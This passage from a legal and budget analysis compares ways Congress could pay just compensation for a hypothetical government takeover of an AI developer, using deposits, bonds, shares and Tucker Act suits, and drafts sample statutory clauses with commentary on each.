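| Design | Cash on day one | Interest on the unpaid part | Final payment if the court says $1.5 trillion | Final payment if the court says $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
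| Silence, so owners use the Tucker Act | None | $300 billion | $1.8 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| A clause preserving the Tucker Act suit | None | $300 billion | $1.8 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| A 75 percent deposit and a valuation court | $1.125 trillion | $75 billion | $450 billion | $2.25 trillion |
| Treasury bonds worth $1.5 trillion | None | None, but the bonds pay interest | None | $1.8 trillion |
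| Successor shares worth $900 billion | None | $120 billion | $720 billion | $2.52 trillion |

A statute that says nothing about payment is the easiest to pass because Congress does not have to mention a price. The owners would get nothing for four years and then a judgment 30 times as large as everything the Judgment Fund paid from 2008 to 2025. The Treasury would have to borrow nearly all of the money, which it could not do if it had reached the federal debt limit. Congress could then delay the payment by not raising the limit, without changing the Fund. If the court doubled the price, the government would owe $3.6 trillion, about half of what it spends in a year.

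An express clause is worth having because it would save the owners from arguing over whether Congress had withdrawn the Tucker Act remedy, and would make it harder for members of Congress to say later that they had never agreed to pay. It would not change any of the figures above, though, and an owner with loans to repay needs money sooner.

With the deposit, the owners would get most of their money immediately. If the government's estimate was right, the final payment would be much smaller, but still seven and a half times the Fund's total for those 18 years. The deposit saves less than the interest column shows, because the Treasury must pay interest on the money it borrows to make the deposit. If it borrowed at 4 percent, the saving over four years would be about $45 billion, not $225 billion. The deposit mainly helps the owners, and it makes Congress face the cost before the taking.

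If the government paid in Treasury bonds, it would not have to raise the cash first, and the owners could sell the bonds. Friendly's ruling on the railroads' certificates supports paying this way, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether bonds are just compensation for a solvent company. The bonds would need a market value of $1.5 trillion, not just a face value of that amount. If many owners sold at once, the price could fall, and the court might have to add a few percent, at $15 billion per percent, to make up the difference.

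Shares in the successor are the weakest form of payment. The government would control the new company, so its decisions would determine how much the shares were worth. If officials stopped selling the company's most profitable model for safety reasons, the former owners' compensation would shrink. In the table, the shares are worth $900 billion, and the owners must sue for the remaining $600 billion. The railroads' creditors faced the same problem with Conrail, but those railroads were bankrupt, unlike a successful AI developer. Congress could reasonably offer shares to owners who want to stay invested, as long as any owner could choose cash or bonds instead.

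### How the cost would appear in the budget

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, treats payments from the Judgment Fund as direct spending, which needs no annual appropriation. It should therefore count the expected compensation even if the statute does not mention it. But in that case the office would have to guess when owners would sue and how much they would win, and supporters of the bill could dispute the estimate. If the statute required a deposit, the estimate would include a definite amount in the first year.

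Federal budget rules count bonds as spending when the government issues them to pay for something, so paying with bonds would not hide the cost. The rules normally also count the full price of shares the government buys, even though it then owns something valuable. A takeover at a fair price would therefore look like a $1.5 trillion loss.

Congress made an exception for the 2008 bank rescue, telling estimators to record the expected net cost of the government's investments, with an allowance for market risk. Under the same rule, if estimators expected the government to recover $1.05 trillion from the AI developer, the recorded cost would be $450 billion. That figure is more informative than the full $1.5 trillion price, but it depends on a forecast of what the company will earn under federal control. Congress should publish both figures, because the Treasury has to raise the full price regardless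 of the forecast.

### Sample clauses

The best combination for a planned takeover is probably a deposit, a valuation court and a guaranteed source for the rest of the compensation. These clauses show how a statute could provide all three for one company, here called Example AI.

**Authority to take**

> On the effective date, the Secretary of the Treasury shall take title to all shares of Example AI, including shares that carry only voting rights. This Act authorizes the obligation to pay just compensation for them.

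The Constitution requires Congress to authorize the takeover, as the steel companies showed in court in 1952. Naming the company and the shares is a policy choice, but it prevents years of argument over whether officials took more than Congress allowed. The second sentence protects the Secretary under the Antideficiency Act, an ordinary statute. In return, Congress can't later claim that it never agreed to the debt.

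**The Tucker Act**

> The Valuation Court shall award the full compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. An owner may sue under 28 U.S.C. 1491 for any part of it that the Valuation Court lacks power to award.

Congress has to leave the owners some way to get full compensation, but it can choose the court. Without the first sentence, a narrow formula like the one for the railroads' certificates might leave a shortfall and force the owners to bring a new claim in another court. The second sentence stops a court from reading the new procedure as a replacement for a fuller remedy, though it carries a small risk of a second lawsuit.

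**Source of funds**

> Congress appropriates $1.125 trillion to be deposited with the Valuation Court on the effective date and released immediately to the owners. The Judgment Fund shall pay the rest of any final award, even though Congress has appropriated money for the deposit.

No court has required a clause like this. Its last few words matter most, because without them the deposit could make the Fund unavailable and leave the owners waiting for Congress to vote again on the remaining $450 billion. The clause takes away much of Congress's control over the final payment and adds more than a trillion dollars to the first year's deficit. It might also need another clause raising the debt limit.

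**Interest**

> The United States shall pay interest on unpaid compensation from the effective date, at the market yield on Treasury securities of similar length, compounded quarterly.

The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for late payment, so it would owe interest even if the statute left out the interest clause. Congress can choose how to calculate the interest, as long as the result is fair. A market rate avoids the flaw in the railroads' certificates, whose fixed 8 percent rate became too low. On an unpaid $375 billion at 5 percent, compounding quarterly would add about $7 billion over four years compared with simple interest.

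**Deadlines**

> The Valuation Court shall issue a preliminary valuation within 6 months and a final award within 24 months. If it misses the 24-month deadline, the Secretary shall pay the owners any amount by which the government's valuation exceeds the deposit.

The Constitution calls for reasonably prompt payment but sets no deadline. A statutory deadline alone would do little, because nobody can punish a court for missing it. The second sentence gives the owners the undisputed money, as Congress could have done for Penn Central in 1976. If the government's experts valued the developer at $1.5 trillion, the owners would receive another $375 billion after two years and stop earning nearly $19 billion a year in interest on it. But a rushed court could make mistakes, and a 1 percent error in the valuation would be worth almost as much as a year of that interest.

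**A right to return the company**

> If the preliminary valuation exceeds $2 trillion, the Secretary shall return the company 60 days later unless Congress has appropriated the excess. The Secretary may keep the fraction of the shares that the deposit has paid for. The United States shall pay for its use of the rest and for any loss its control caused.

This clause lets Congress reconsider, as Justice Douglas thought it had wanted to do in 1973. The Constitution would require payment for the temporary taking anyway, but the rest of the clause is a policy choice. The Rail Act let one house of Congress reject a plan, but the Supreme Court struck down such vetoes in 1983, so the clause makes return the default.

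The deposit makes it difficult to return the company. Thousands of shareholders would already have spent their part of it, and the government would struggle to collect $1.125 trillion from them. If the preliminary valuation was $3 trillion, the deposit would have paid for 37.5 percent of the company, so the government could keep that stake and return the other 62.5 percent. The owners might object that a large federal shareholder made their shares less valuable, and they could claim for that loss under the last sentence of the clause.

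The right to return the company is useful only if the government acts quickly. At a rent of 5 percent a year, eight months' use of a $3 trillion company would cost about $100 billion, far less than the extra $1.5 trillion for keeping it. After two years, the best researchers and many customers might have left. If federal control had reduced the company's value to $1 trillion, the government could owe up to $2 trillion for the damage, and returning the company would save very little.
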